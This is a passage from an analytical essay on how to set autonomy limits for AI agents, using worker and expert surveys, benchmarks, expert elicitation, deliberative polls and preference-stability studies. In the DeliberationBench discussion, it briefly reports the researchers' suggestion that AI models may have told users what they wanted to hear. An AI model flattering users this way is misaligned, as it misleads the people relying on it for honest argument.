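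In some occupations, the gap between workers' and experts' ratings is large. Financial examiners, who check that banks follow the rules, mostly chose H4, while the experts chose H1. Bookkeeping clerks, whose work is the closest in the database to paying household bills, mostly chose H2, while the experts chose H1. Aerospace engineers chose a lower level than the experts, H3 rather than H5.

Shao and colleagues read the 47.5 per cent as a preference for more human agency than the technology requires. But they asked what would be "needed", as Wheeler and colleagues did in a similar question, so workers and experts were both estimating the same thing. The workers may have underestimated the agents, in which case a good demonstration would close much of the gap. Or the experts may have underestimated the job, since a PhD student in computer science has probably never worked as a bank examiner.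 If so, a developer should side with the workers even on technical grounds. A third possibility is that the workers reported what they wanted rather than what was needed, in which case no demonstration of competence would resolve the disagreement. One of the reasons they could tick for needing collaboration was that the task involved high-stakes decisions "which I would like to control".

The data cannot separate these explanations, and the wording of H3 makes this harder. H3 describes a partnership that outperforms either party alone, so no answer fits a worker who wants to share a task that the agent would do better alone.

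### How reliable the ratings are

Shao and colleagues collected 7,016 task ratings from 1,678 workers, then dropped the smaller occupations. The 844 remaining tasks therefore have at most about eight ratings each on average. The researchers used a statistical model to account for workers' backgrounds and attitudes. Only about 5 per cent of the remaining variation in desire was between tasks (a variance of 0.066), and the rest was between individual answers (1.254).

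Averaging over several workers helps. With *n* ratings per task, the share of the variation between task averages that reflects real differences between tasks is

0.066 / (0.066 + 1.254/*n*).

For *n* = 8 this is about 30 per cent, so most of the variation between tasks comes from who happened to answer. A survey would need about 76 workers per task to raise the share to 80 per cent. The highest and lowest averages are especially doubtful. Tax preparers' average for scheduling appointments with clients was 5.00, the maximum, and many of the other extreme averages end in .50, .33 or .67, as averages of very few answers tend to.

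Shao and colleagues checked their results on 238 "high-signal" tasks, where differences between tasks accounted for 40.5 per cent of the variation. But they chose tasks on which workers agreed with one another and whose averages were far from the overall mean, which would raise that figure even if the answers were random. The shares of the four zones barely changed in this subset, so the overall proportions may be more stable than the position of any single task, on which an autonomy limit for that task depends.

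The experts agreed with one another moderately well. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement that Lubars and Tan also used, is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement among ratings of the same task and *D*ₑ is the disagreement to expect if someone shuffled all the ratings at random across the tasks. Alpha was 0.539 for capability and 0.511 for the necessary human involvement, so the experts disagreed a little under half as much as chance would produce. Researchers who use the measure commonly want at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. With as few as two experts per task, a different pair could have moved many tasks from one zone to another.

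Two workers, such as recruiters, can want different amounts of help and both be right about what they want. But if two experts disagree about whether current agents can do a task, such as checking a nursing licence, at least one of them is wrong, and a test could show which.

### What has changed since early 2025

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) have since built such a test, *JobBench*, using WORKBank to choose what to test. They picked 35 occupations in which workers' average desire for automation was above 3, and wrote 130 tasks based on duties those workers wanted to hand over. In each task, the agent gets a folder of documents, some of which conflict, and has to produce a finished piece of work. It earns the marks for a line of reasoning only if every step is correct.

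The best of 36 combinations of model and software, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, scored 45.9 per cent on the harder half of JobBench's tasks in May 2026. That looks low compared with the experts' ratings from a year earlier, which put three-quarters of the WORKBank tasks in the high-capability zones. The experts may have been too generous, but JobBench is also a difficult test. Scores on its easier half were 26 to 31 points higher.

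Both running cases have a counterpart among the 35 occupations. On the JobBench website, GPT-5.2 scores 88 per cent on the tasks for human resources specialists, while the newer GPT-5.4 scores 56 and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 47. For bookkeeping and accounting clerks, the three models score 17, 19 and 51, in the same order. The harder half has only about two tasks per occupation, so an older model can beat its successor by luck. These figures are too rough to set a limit for either agent. Li and colleagues also warn against using the benchmark to decide whether an AI system can work without human oversight in high-stakes settings.

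The May scores are already out of date. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 later topped the benchmark, according to *JobBench rankings provided by Radha Poovendran*, a notice from ACTION, a research institute whose members helped build the benchmark. Agents have also improved quickly on other tests. In 2024, the best agent completed 43 per cent of a set of 690 simulated office tasks, such as managing email and scheduling meetings. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) found that completion had roughly doubled on a corrected version of the test, and that the same performance cost about a hundredth as much. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on their own research organisation's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two leading models averaged 65 per cent by the standards the organisation applies to its staff. AI had failed every task in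 an earlier attempt to automate one researcher's job there.

Agents may also be getting better at asking for human input at the right time. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes a model that asks for clarification when needed and checks in before important actions. If it does so reliably, work that needed constant supervision in early 2025 might now need only one question. Anyone using WORKBank to set limits today should therefore replace the experts' ratings with recent test results and expect the workers' estimates of "needed" collaboration to have changed too.

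### Structured ways of asking experts

Even recent tests leave gaps that only judgement can fill, such as how often an agent will fail on invoices unlike any in the test. WORKBank asks a couple of experts for a number, which is a weak way to get that judgement. Delphi is the best known of the more careful methods for eliciting expert judgement. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the method's principles of repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction to work by Dalkey and Helmer in 1963. Each expert answers alone, a coordinator circulates the group's answers and reasons without names, and everyone answers again. The anonymity makes it harder for a prominent expert's guess to sway the rest.

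The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a modified Delphi method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes its steps. For example, experts could use it to estimate how many of 1,000 qualified applicants a screening agent would wrongly reject. Each expert studies the agent and its test results, then writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. The group discusses the differences and may discover that one expert had counted applicants with foreign diplomas as qualified and another had not. Everyone then makes a second estimate, without having to agree or change their mind, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

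In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which used this protocol, nine cybersecurity experts gave four numbers for each question: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. For the screening agent, an expert might guess 30 wrongful rejections, with a range from 10 to 80 and 70 per cent confidence. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence, because people asked for a 90 per cent range tend to make it too narrow.

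Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried IDEA in a two-hour online workshop. They told experts that a criminal group had a 25 per cent probability of creating working malware without AI, and asked how likely the group would be to succeed with the help of a language model. The average estimates were 30 to 35 per cent with the models of the time and 40 to 65 per cent with models that could solve the hardest tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark. Individual estimates varied widely, and only seven of the twenty invited experts answered every question. The researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question. Those experts had a moderator, so people filling in a survey alone surely misread questions too.

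Unlike WORKBank, however, the workshop asked experts for an estimate at each of five levels of AI ability rather than for "current" AI. Murray and colleagues defined each level by the hardest benchmark task the model could solve. When a new model appears, someone can test it and look up the matching estimate without consulting the experts again. The same approach would suit a screening agent, with experts estimating wrongful rejections for agents that misread one, five or ten career histories in a hundred.

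A simple average treats all experts as equally good. Roger Cooke's method, which dates from 1991, gives more weight to those with a better record. The experts first answer test questions to which the organisers know the answers and the experts do not. For each one they give a median and a range that should contain the truth nine times out of ten. An expert's calibration score, *C*, measures how well the true values fit the stated probabilities: over 20 questions, about 18 should be inside the ranges. The information score, *I*, rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can be well calibrated by giving absurdly wide ones. Expert *i* then gets a weight

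*wᵢ* ∝ *Cᵢ* × *Iᵢ*,

or no weight at all if the calibration is too poor. The method combines whole probability distributions, but single numbers show the effect. If one expert expects 40 wrongful rejections and another expects 120, the plain average is 80. If the first expert's record earns three times the weight, the combined estimate is 60.

Test questions for a screening agent could come from audits of older hiring software. Finding enough questions would be harder for new kinds of agent, and an expert who understood the old software well may have no special insight into the new agent.

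### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Cooke's method works only for questions whose answers someone can eventually check. An auditor can count the qualified applicants a system rejected, but can't determine by counting how many wrongful rejections are acceptable. No expert can build a record of accuracy on that question, so there is no basis for giving an AI researcher's answer more weight than an applicant's.

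Experts can estimate how often an agent fails, how much damage a failure does and whether anyone can undo it. Suppose they conclude that a bill-paying agent makes one wrong payment in 2,000, that the average wrong payment is $150, and that the bank recovers 60 per cent of the money. The expected loss per bill is

(1/2,000) × $150 × 0.4 = $0.03,

or $3.60 a year for someone with ten bills a month. Many people would gladly pay that to be rid of the chore. But someone with $100 left at the end of the month could miss the rent because of a single wrong payment, even if the bank refunds it three weeks later. That person can accept every number in the estimate and still reasonably want to approve each bill.

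The screening case is harder because the people who bear the risk don't choose the agent. Suppose experts estimate that an agent wrongly rejects 30 of 1,000 qualified applicants and that a tired recruiter would reject 40. The employer has good reason to switch, and applicants as a group do better too. But the agent's 30 may nearly all be people who took years off to raise children, while the recruiter's 40 are spread roughly at random. Experts can estimate this pattern too, but whether ten fewer mistakes justify concentrating the rest on one group is a question of fairness, and applicants have at least as good a claim to be heard on it as experts do.

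Estimating harms and deciding whether to accept them partly overlap. Before experts can count wrongful rejections, someone has to define "qualified", and a definition that requires unbroken employment would leave the parents' rejections out of the count. Estimating "how badly" people are harmed raises a similar problem, since lost dollars are easier to estimate than the humiliation of a rejection. The people affected should therefore have a say in which harms the experts count, as well as in what to do about the total.

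People can reasonably leave decisions about acceptable risk to experts, and they may prefer to if the alternative is being asked about every technical detail. Engineers, for example, set safety margins for bridges without surveying drivers. But they work to standards that public bodies have adopted and can change. Their training alone would not entitle them to trade other people's safety against cost.

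Who decides matters more because experts and the public seem to differ a great deal in what they want. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues surveyed both groups for the Pew Research Center in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reported that 56 per cent of the experts and 17 per cent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Fifty-one per cent of the public were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15 per cent of the experts.

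The experts may be more optimistic than the public partly because they understand the technology better. But they also chose to work on it, and many earn their living from it. Their optimism is about AI in general, so it is poor evidence on whether a particular agent should pay a bill or reject an applicant unsupervised. If a regulator let a panel of such experts choose the acceptable level of risk, the limits would probably be looser than most of the public would choose, and only part of the difference would be due to the experts' better information.

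## Opinions after information and discussion

If experts are more optimistic about AI than the public largely because they know more about it, the public's views should move closer to the experts' as people learn more. Researchers can test this with a deliberative poll, which surveys the same people before and after they learn about an issue and discuss it. James Fishkin, a political scientist who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, devised the method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly.

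### How a deliberative poll works

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a poll on AI chatbots that the lab ran with Meta in October 2023. YouGov first surveyed 4,082 Americans, of whom 1,357 were interested in joining a discussion. The organisers invited 968 of them and put the other 389 in a control group, which was asked to complete both surveys without a briefing or discussion. The discussions had 393 participants, and 238 members of the control group completed the second survey. YouGov weighted both groups to match the population on traits such as age, gender and education.

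The briefing covered 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave, with arguments for and against. An advisory committee checked it and supplied many of the experts. Over a weekend, participants alternated between small groups and plenary sessions, where experts with competing views answered questions that the groups had agreed on. Software moderated the groups. Groups typically have 5 to 12 people, and each speaker has up to 45 seconds before the next person in the queue takes over (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Polarization*). The software also prompts people who haven't spoken. After the last plenary session, participants answer the survey questions again.

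The control group is there because people's answers can change without any discussion. They may have read the news in the meantime, or the first survey may have made them think. The estimated effect of the poll is therefore

(participants' change) − (control group's change).

This comparison is weaker than a good drug trial. About 59 per cent of the invited Americans did not take part, while 39 per cent of the control group skipped the second survey. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from people who only fill in another questionnaire, even if the organisers assigned them at random.

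### A Norwegian poll on decisions about other people

*Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad, Fishkin and colleagues, 2024) reports the most useful figures for the screening case. In Norway, in June and September 2022, 118 participants and 89 controls rated their support for using AI in three government decisions: where to settle refugees, whom to invite to a meeting about returning to work after sick leave, and whom to release on parole. The scale ran from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), with 4 as neutral.

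| Decision | Participants, before and after | Control group, before and after | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28, 5.22 | 4.19, 4.26 | +0.88 |
| Inviting people on sick leave | 4.32, 5.17 | 4.00, 4.06 | +0.80 |
| Granting parole | 3.58, 4.49 | 3.49, 3.42 | +0.97 |

Participants' support rose by almost a point for every decision, while the control group's barely moved. None of the three differences is likely to be due to chance. On parole, participants moved from mild opposition to between neutral and "support somewhat". Opposition to AI in decisions about other people can therefore soften considerably in a day.

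We can't tell from the poll what level of autonomy the participants had in mind. The question was whether the authorities should be "opening up the use of artificial intelligence when deciding who should be paroled". As with the Rutgers question about AI assistance, someone could support this while picturing an AI that only advises an official. The poll also took place before the release of ChatGPT, when most participants had little experience of AI.

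### The Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on AI agents in November 2025, with 503 participants from the United States and India. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in the initiative. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to these riskier uses if the agent had safeguards for privacy or user control, such as asking for approval before finalising an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

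The two summaries compare opinions about agents with and without safeguards, not opinions before and after the discussion, so the finding about safeguards doesn't show that discussion made people more willing to let agents act alone. The summaries give no scores for individual proposals from either survey, and Meta refers readers to Stanford's full report for details. Without the scores, we can't say how many participants changed their minds, or whether Americans and Indians moved in the same direction.

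The safeguard also removes much of the agent's autonomy, since the user must still decide on every payment. The finding supports having the agent ask before paying by default, but provides little evidence about whether it could pay a regular $60 bill without asking.

This default agrees with the Global Dialogues survey, in which about eight in ten people preferred agents that ask first. The two results aren't fully independent, because the Collective Intelligence Project, which ran the survey, supplied the survey's findings to the forum and helped vet the briefing.

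An earlier poll by Stanford and Meta, held in October 2024, suggests that people also care about knowing what an agent has done. About 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed 19 proposals, and about 1,000 others formed the control groups. According to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary by CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, participants were less comfortable with agents completing tasks autonomously if this was not transparent to them. They also preferred to actively choose what an agent remembers about them, rather than rely on a default or be asked only once. Some people might therefore accept an agent that pays a bill and sends a receipt, but object to one that pays without telling them.

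Stanford announced a second industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies and a broader scope. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's page for a July 2026 symposium, *Understanding AI Adoption*, still listed only the 2025 forum.

### The US deliberation on AI policies

The forum concentrated on what users want from agents. A month earlier, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab had organised a poll on AI that makes decisions about people, including in the workplace, healthcare and housing. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the poll's subject as the proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which covers consumer rights and the legal duties of those who develop and deploy predictive systems. The organisers recruited 202 participants nationwide and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67.

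This design suits the screening case better than the forum's, because participants discussed the duties of the organisation using the AI as well as the rights of the people it judges. It also has control groups, which neither summary of the forum mentions. But the groups are small. Suppose that about half of each group supports a proposal after the discussion. The national participants and controls would then have to differ by about 9 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, since

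1.96 × √(0.25/202 + 0.25/273) ≈ 0.09.

For Colorado the figure is 18 points. Comparing each person's answers before and after would be somewhat more precise, but a poll of this size is still better for measuring large shifts of opinion than fine distinctions, such as whether a recruiter should sign every rejection or check one in ten.

The poll covered predictive algorithms that make decisions, but not generative AI. Its results could help a legislator decide what an employer owes a rejected applicant. If an agent reads applications, ranks them and writes the emails, the results are less likely to settle which step it should stop at.

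### Briefings without discussion

A public consultation survey keeps the briefing and the opposing arguments but drops the small groups and the live experts. It costs far less per person because respondents can complete it alone in about 20 minutes. For example, for the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers at the University of Maryland gave 1,202 American adults a short account of AI's benefits and risks. They then described a proposal to require tests of any new AI program that makes decisions with significant effects on people, such as whether to hire someone. A program that failed the tests could not go into general use.

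Respondents read five arguments for the proposal, alternating with five against, and said how convincing each was. They then rated the proposal from 0 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (very acceptable), with 5 meaning "just tolerable", and finally said whether they favoured or opposed it.

Arguments on both sides convinced a majority of people. For example, 83 per cent were convinced by the argument that government should prevent harm from AI as it does with new drugs, and 60 per cent by the reply that government should wait for clear evidence of a problem. At least 43 per cent must have found both convincing. In the end, 79 per cent favoured the proposal, compared with 81 per cent in 2024, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

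The acceptability scale is useful for setting limits. Seventy per cent of respondents rated the proposal above 5 and another 15 per cent rated it exactly 5, so 85 per cent found it at least tolerable. With an acceptance threshold of 80 per cent, the proposal would pass if a rating of 5 counted as acceptance, but fail if only higher ratings counted. A survey about a bill-paying agent could use the same scale for each autonomy level to show which limits people would tolerate as well as which they prefer.

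However, support for testing is weak evidence of support for AI in hiring, because someone who wants no AI in hiring has good reason to favour a test that would keep some of it out. The survey also didn't ask for opinions before the 20-minute reading briefing and had no control group that skipped it, so we can't tell what the reading changed.

### Learning, conformity and framing

When participants change their opinions, they may have learned something, conformed to their group, or responded to how the briefing presented the issue. The difference matters for setting autonomy limits because only learning is a reason to trust the later answer more than the earlier one.

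There is some direct evidence that participants learned. Norwegian participants reported knowing more about AI and about two of the three decisions after the poll than before, while the control group reported little change. These are self-reports, however, and people who have spent a day on a subject will naturally feel better informed. In the 2024 poll on agents, participants came to understand some facts about AI better but still found the more technical points difficult.

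Goyal and colleagues looked for evidence of reconsideration in how people's positions changed relative to one another. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla rate a proposal to let agents pay small bills alone at 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. After a discussion, their ratings are 4, 5 and 6. All three are now closer together but in the same order, as they would be if everyone had simply drifted towards the middle. If Ana instead ends at 5, Ben at 4 and Carla at 6, the group has the same average and the same spread, but Ana has overtaken Ben. Goyal and colleagues measure this reshuffling with Kendall's rank correlation,

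τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

It is 1 in the first outcome and (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3 in the second.

Goyal and colleagues applied the measure to two of Meta's deliberative polls, the one on chatbots and a 2022 poll in 32 countries about virtual worlds. Participants changed order more than the control group did on 41 of 44 questions in the chatbot poll and 69 of 71 in the virtual worlds poll. The researchers take this as a sign that deliberation makes people reconsider their positions.

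The effect is consistent but small. The share of pairs that swap places is (1 − τ)/2. In the chatbot poll, the median τ was 0.385 for the control group and 0.327 for participants, so about 31 and 34 per cent of pairs swapped places. Most of the reshuffling therefore happened without any briefing or discussion, since the control group only answered the same questions twice.

Reshuffling in the ranking doesn't rule out conformity either. Goyal and colleagues ranked participants across the whole sample, but people conform to those they talk to. If Ana sat with enthusiasts and Ben with sceptics, each could have moved towards their own group without learning anything, and Ana would still have overtaken Ben in the ranking. A test for conformity would have to compare people within the same small group.

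Changes in the spread of opinion are better evidence that participants weren't simply conforming. Disagreement grew on 28 of the 71 questions among participants in the 2022 poll, whereas answers in the control groups moved closer together on nearly every question. Discussion evidently revealed some disagreements, which is hard to explain if participants were all drifting towards a common view.

Goyal and colleagues also studied what people said, using a 2021 poll of 617 participants on political and economic reforms at American colleges. A language model rated 6,232 statements for how far they supported the proposal under discussion, whether they included examples or anecdotes, and whether they added anything new. Groups' opinions shifted towards the position their members had voiced. A half-point rise in average support, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with a shift in opinion of about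 0.8 points out of 10. The opinions of participants who had said nothing on the topic also shifted, though somewhat less.

This link between talk and opinion was stronger in groups that gave more examples and anecdotes, while new ideas made no clear difference. This suggests that persuasion played a part, because the reasons given shouldn't matter if people were just following the majority. But an anecdote can persuade without being representative. For example, one participant's story about an agent that paid a forged invoice could turn a group against automatic payments, even if such errors are very rare. The poll also had no control group, and people who had already changed their minds while reading the briefing may have voiced their new opinions in the discussion.

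*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) isolates the effect of the group in another way, by replacing group discussion with conversations with AI. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans. Most discussed policy proposals with one of six AI models, for ten minutes on average, while a control group talked to a model about travel. The 65 proposals came from four earlier deliberative polls, so the researchers could compare the changes in opinion with those in the polls.

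Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support in the AI conversations, both for American political issues and for rules about chatbots. The control group showed no such link. People in a private chat have no group to agree with, so group pressure probably doesn't explain all of the shift in deliberative polls, and some of it seems to come from the arguments.

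On average, however, the deliberative polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points out of 10, while the AI conversations hardly changed it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear. Perhaps people also soften their views when they meet someone who disagrees, either because they understand the other side better or because they want to get along.

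Ten-minute chats are much cheaper than deliberative polls, but it would be risky for a company to use them instead for questions about agents, because its own model would be advising people on how much freedom to give its products. A link between the average opinion shifts in chats and polls also doesn't mean that both would produce the same level of support for any one proposal.

Framing is the hardest explanation to exclude, because everyone in a poll usually gets the same briefing. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that even in Stanford's process, someone must choose what information to include. The Maryland survey shows how this choice could matter. Three of the five arguments for testing described actual harms, such as a program that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, but none of the five arguments against testing described a comparable case, such as a test delaying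 a useful program. Experts from both sides had reviewed the arguments, and examples are a legitimate form of evidence. But the argument that most people found "very convincing" was the one that used the unemployment case.

Researchers could measure framing effects by randomly assigning participants different but equally accurate briefings. For the screening agent, one briefing might open with a program rejecting a qualified nurse, and another with a tired recruiter overlooking one. If the two groups chose different autonomy levels, the result would depend too much on the briefing to justify a binding limit.

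### Companies as sponsors

The companies behind the Industry-Wide Forum build or use AI agents, and the forum's agenda came from questions the industry was considering. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* promised that the forum would "improve product market fit" and help build trust and legitimacy with users. Such sponsorship is common. Malkin and Alnemr's *Big tech driven deliberative projects* examines deliberative democracy projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned.

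The organisers did take precautions. Stanford ran the forum, and academics and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance and accuracy. Some of these reviewers also answered participants' questions. The findings didn't especially favour the sponsors. For instance, participants were wary of agents in finance, and PayPal was one of the sponsors.

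These precautions protect the answers more than the choice of questions. Meta lists the guiding questions as "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" Both assume that people will use agents, and the second leaves out people who are affected by an agent but don't use it. This omission is fairly harmless for an agent that pays bills, but for one that screens job applicants it excludes the applicants, who might have asked whether employers should use such agents at all, or who compensates a person the agent wrongly rejects.

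Companies also have an interest in the method itself if information tends to make people more favourable to AI. After the 2023 chatbot poll, the share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent, and it rose in the other three countries too. But sponsorship can't fully explain such shifts. Support for AI also rose in the Norwegian poll, which had funding from the Research Council of Norway, according to *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, a page by fAIrgov, the project that ran the poll.

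A sponsor could answer much of the objection by letting consumer groups, unions and job seekers add their own proposals, and publishing the scores for every proposal. Until then, the forum is reasonable evidence about which safeguards users want, but weak evidence that the public accepts the uses the companies have in mind.

### Participants who no longer resemble the public

Few people accept an invitation to deliberate. The Norwegian researchers drew 24,001 people at random from the population and recruited 207, fewer than one in a hundred. Sixty-one per cent of participants had higher education, compared with 37 per cent of everyone drawn. Participants were fairly similar to the population in gender, income and place of birth, but people over 70 were under-represented. Weighting the results by age, gender and county hardly changed them, but this does not directly correct for the difference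 in education. Payment might bring in a broader group, since fAIrgov's page describes an experiment in which larger payments made people more willing to attend.

Taking part in the poll makes participants less typical of the people they are supposed to represent, because they end up with more information and more experience of AI. In the chatbot poll, the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5 to 71.3 per cent between the two surveys.

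Defenders of deliberative polls can reply that the polls are meant to inform participants. Ordinary surveys already measure what people think without a briefing, and there would be little point in providing one if participants had to remain uninformed to count as representative. This is convincing up to a point, but the usefulness of an informed opinion depends on the limit being set. The default for a bill-paying agent has to suit people who have never attended a briefing and may not recognise a forged invoice. If informed participants are happy with automatic payments because they know how to check the log, their answer is a poor guide to the default for everyone else. A regulator deciding what a screening agent may do has more reason to consult informed people, because applicants can't adjust the agent, however much they know. None of this settles whether considered judgements also carry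 more authority.

### How long the change lasts

The Stanford lab hopes that deliberative polls can provide "durable steers" for AI. But participants in its polls answer the second survey right after the final session, when the arguments are fresh and they have just spent hours with their group. Some may return to their old opinions within weeks. Support for testing AI was steady in the Maryland surveys of 2024 and 2025, but this doesn't show that informed opinions last, because respondents read a briefing just before answering each time.

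If opinions fade because people forget relevant facts, the answer they gave at the end of the poll may be the better guide, since a judgement can still be sound after the person has forgotten the reasons for it. If opinions fade because the pressure to agree has gone, the later answer is the better guide. Interviewing participants and controls again after six months, with a short test of what they remember, would help distinguish between these two causes.

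Even lasting opinions can become outdated. Hewitt and colleagues left topics such as immigration out of their experiment because too much had changed since the last deliberative poll, and they expect the same problem with AI. Participants in the Industry-Wide Forum may have been cautious about money partly because of errors that agents now make less often, and they could not have considered frauds invented since. A company that uses the forum's results to set a payment limit today should at least ask a new sample the main questions, after briefing it on current agents.

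## Whether people give the same answer twice

People also change their answers when nobody has briefed them or given them anything to discuss. If many do, a limit on an AI agent could depend on the day of the survey. To measure a person's response stability, researchers ask the same either/or question several times and calculate

response stability = (times the person gave their more common answer) / (times they answered).

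If a user says eight times out of ten that an agent may pay a $60 bill alone, and the other two times that they would want to approve it, their stability is 80 per cent. The lowest possible score is 50 per cent, but someone who tossed a coin every time would average about 62 per cent over ten answers, because one side usually comes up more often by chance.

No published study appears to have measured whether people give the same answers when asked about AI autonomy more than once. The two closest studies asked people to decide who should get a kidney. They are useful here because that decision, like those about AI autonomy, makes people weigh competing considerations and has no agreed right answer.

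### Who should get the kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed people pairs of fictional patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two experiments, the patients differed in features such as the years of life they stood to gain and time on the waiting list. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of features shuffled to make the repeats hard to spot. Fifty-two people answered at least half of the questions.

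On three of the repeated pairs, more than 99 per cent of answers favoured the same patient, and average stability was about 99 per cent. People were divided on the other three pairs, where stability was 86 to 88 per cent. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the difference, because participants had to confirm each choice and took back fewer than 2 per cent of them, and they spent longer on answers that departed from their usual choice. They were least consistent when their other choices suggested they valued the two patients almost equally.

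Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people over three to five sessions, about two days apart. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other. The general public may change their answers more often than this. The 404 were those among the original 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, so they were probably more careful than most.

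It is hard to say whether people's answers about agents would be more or less stable. The participants had no personal stake in the kidney, and people may have firmer views about their own money. But few people have used an agent that can spend it, which could make their answers less stable. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study of dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8 to 20 per cent of participants switched sides. An error rate of around 15 per cent is therefore a reasonable guess for a divisive question about autonomy, but nobody has measured it.

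Boerstler and colleagues point out that people waver on difficult cases, which also reveal the most about where they draw the line. This makes it hard to set a limit for an agent. Most users could probably say reliably that an agent may pay a $20 phone bill on its own and may not send $5,000 to a new payee. But the limit has to be set among cases like a $300 repair bill, about which they may give different answers from week to week.

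### Changes of mind and noise

A changed answer is sometimes an improvement. Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, such as those from reflection, from arbitrary ones caused by tiredness or wandering attention. They argue that an AI system should follow only the legitimate ones. Discussion and better AI can also lead to real changes of opinion.

The researchers looked for changes in how people decided by fitting a statistical model to each participant's choices in each session. The model estimated how much weight the person gave to eight features of the patients, such as their number of children. When sessions were further apart, their models' predictions for new pairs of patients matched less often, though the link was weak (a correlation of −0.12).

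Boerstler and colleagues fitted models to each participant's answers from two sessions. The two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs, only slightly more than the 73 per cent for models of two different people. Part of the disagreement between sessions comes from the method, because models fitted to artificial participants who always followed a fixed rule still agreed on only 89 per cent of pairs.

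In the study by Keswani and colleagues, the more stable participants came to rely more heavily on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, or they may have worked out what they cared about. Similarly, a user might at first consider the payee, amount and due date of each bill, but by the third week look only at the amount. The earlier answers are the better guide to a limit if the user is tired, but the later ones are better if the user has realised that only large losses matter.

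Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't separate these explanations, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. Asking the same question a third time would also help, since a considered change should be more likely to last than a random one. Neither check is conclusive, because people can invent reasons afterwards, and a misleading advertisement can change someone's mind permanently.

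### What noise does to a limit

Suppose a share *p* of people would accept an agent that pays regular bills alone, and everyone gives the opposite of their true answer with probability *e*. The survey then measures

*m* = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*.

| True support | Measured with 5% errors | Measured with 15% errors | Measured with 25% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 22% | 30% |
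| 55% | 54.5% | 53.5% | 52.5% |
| 90% | 86% | 78% | 70% |

Errors pull every result towards 50 per cent. With an error rate of 15 per cent, true support of 55 per cent is measured as 53.5 per cent, which is still a majority. True support of 90 per cent is measured as 78 per cent, so the agent wrongly fails an acceptance threshold of 80 per cent. It would need true support of about 93 per cent to pass. Errors are therefore a bigger problem for a high threshold than for a simple majority.

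Noise in people's answers makes even the majority harder to detect. With 500 respondents, the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 55 per cent from an even split but too large to distinguish 53.5 per cent. A survey would need about twice as many people to compensate.

If researchers know the error rate, they can correct for it:

*p* = (*m* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*).

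They can estimate the error rate, *e*, by asking some respondents twice. The two answers differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). With an error rate of 15 per cent, 25.5 per cent of people would change their answer, so a retest in which a quarter switch is less alarming than it looks.

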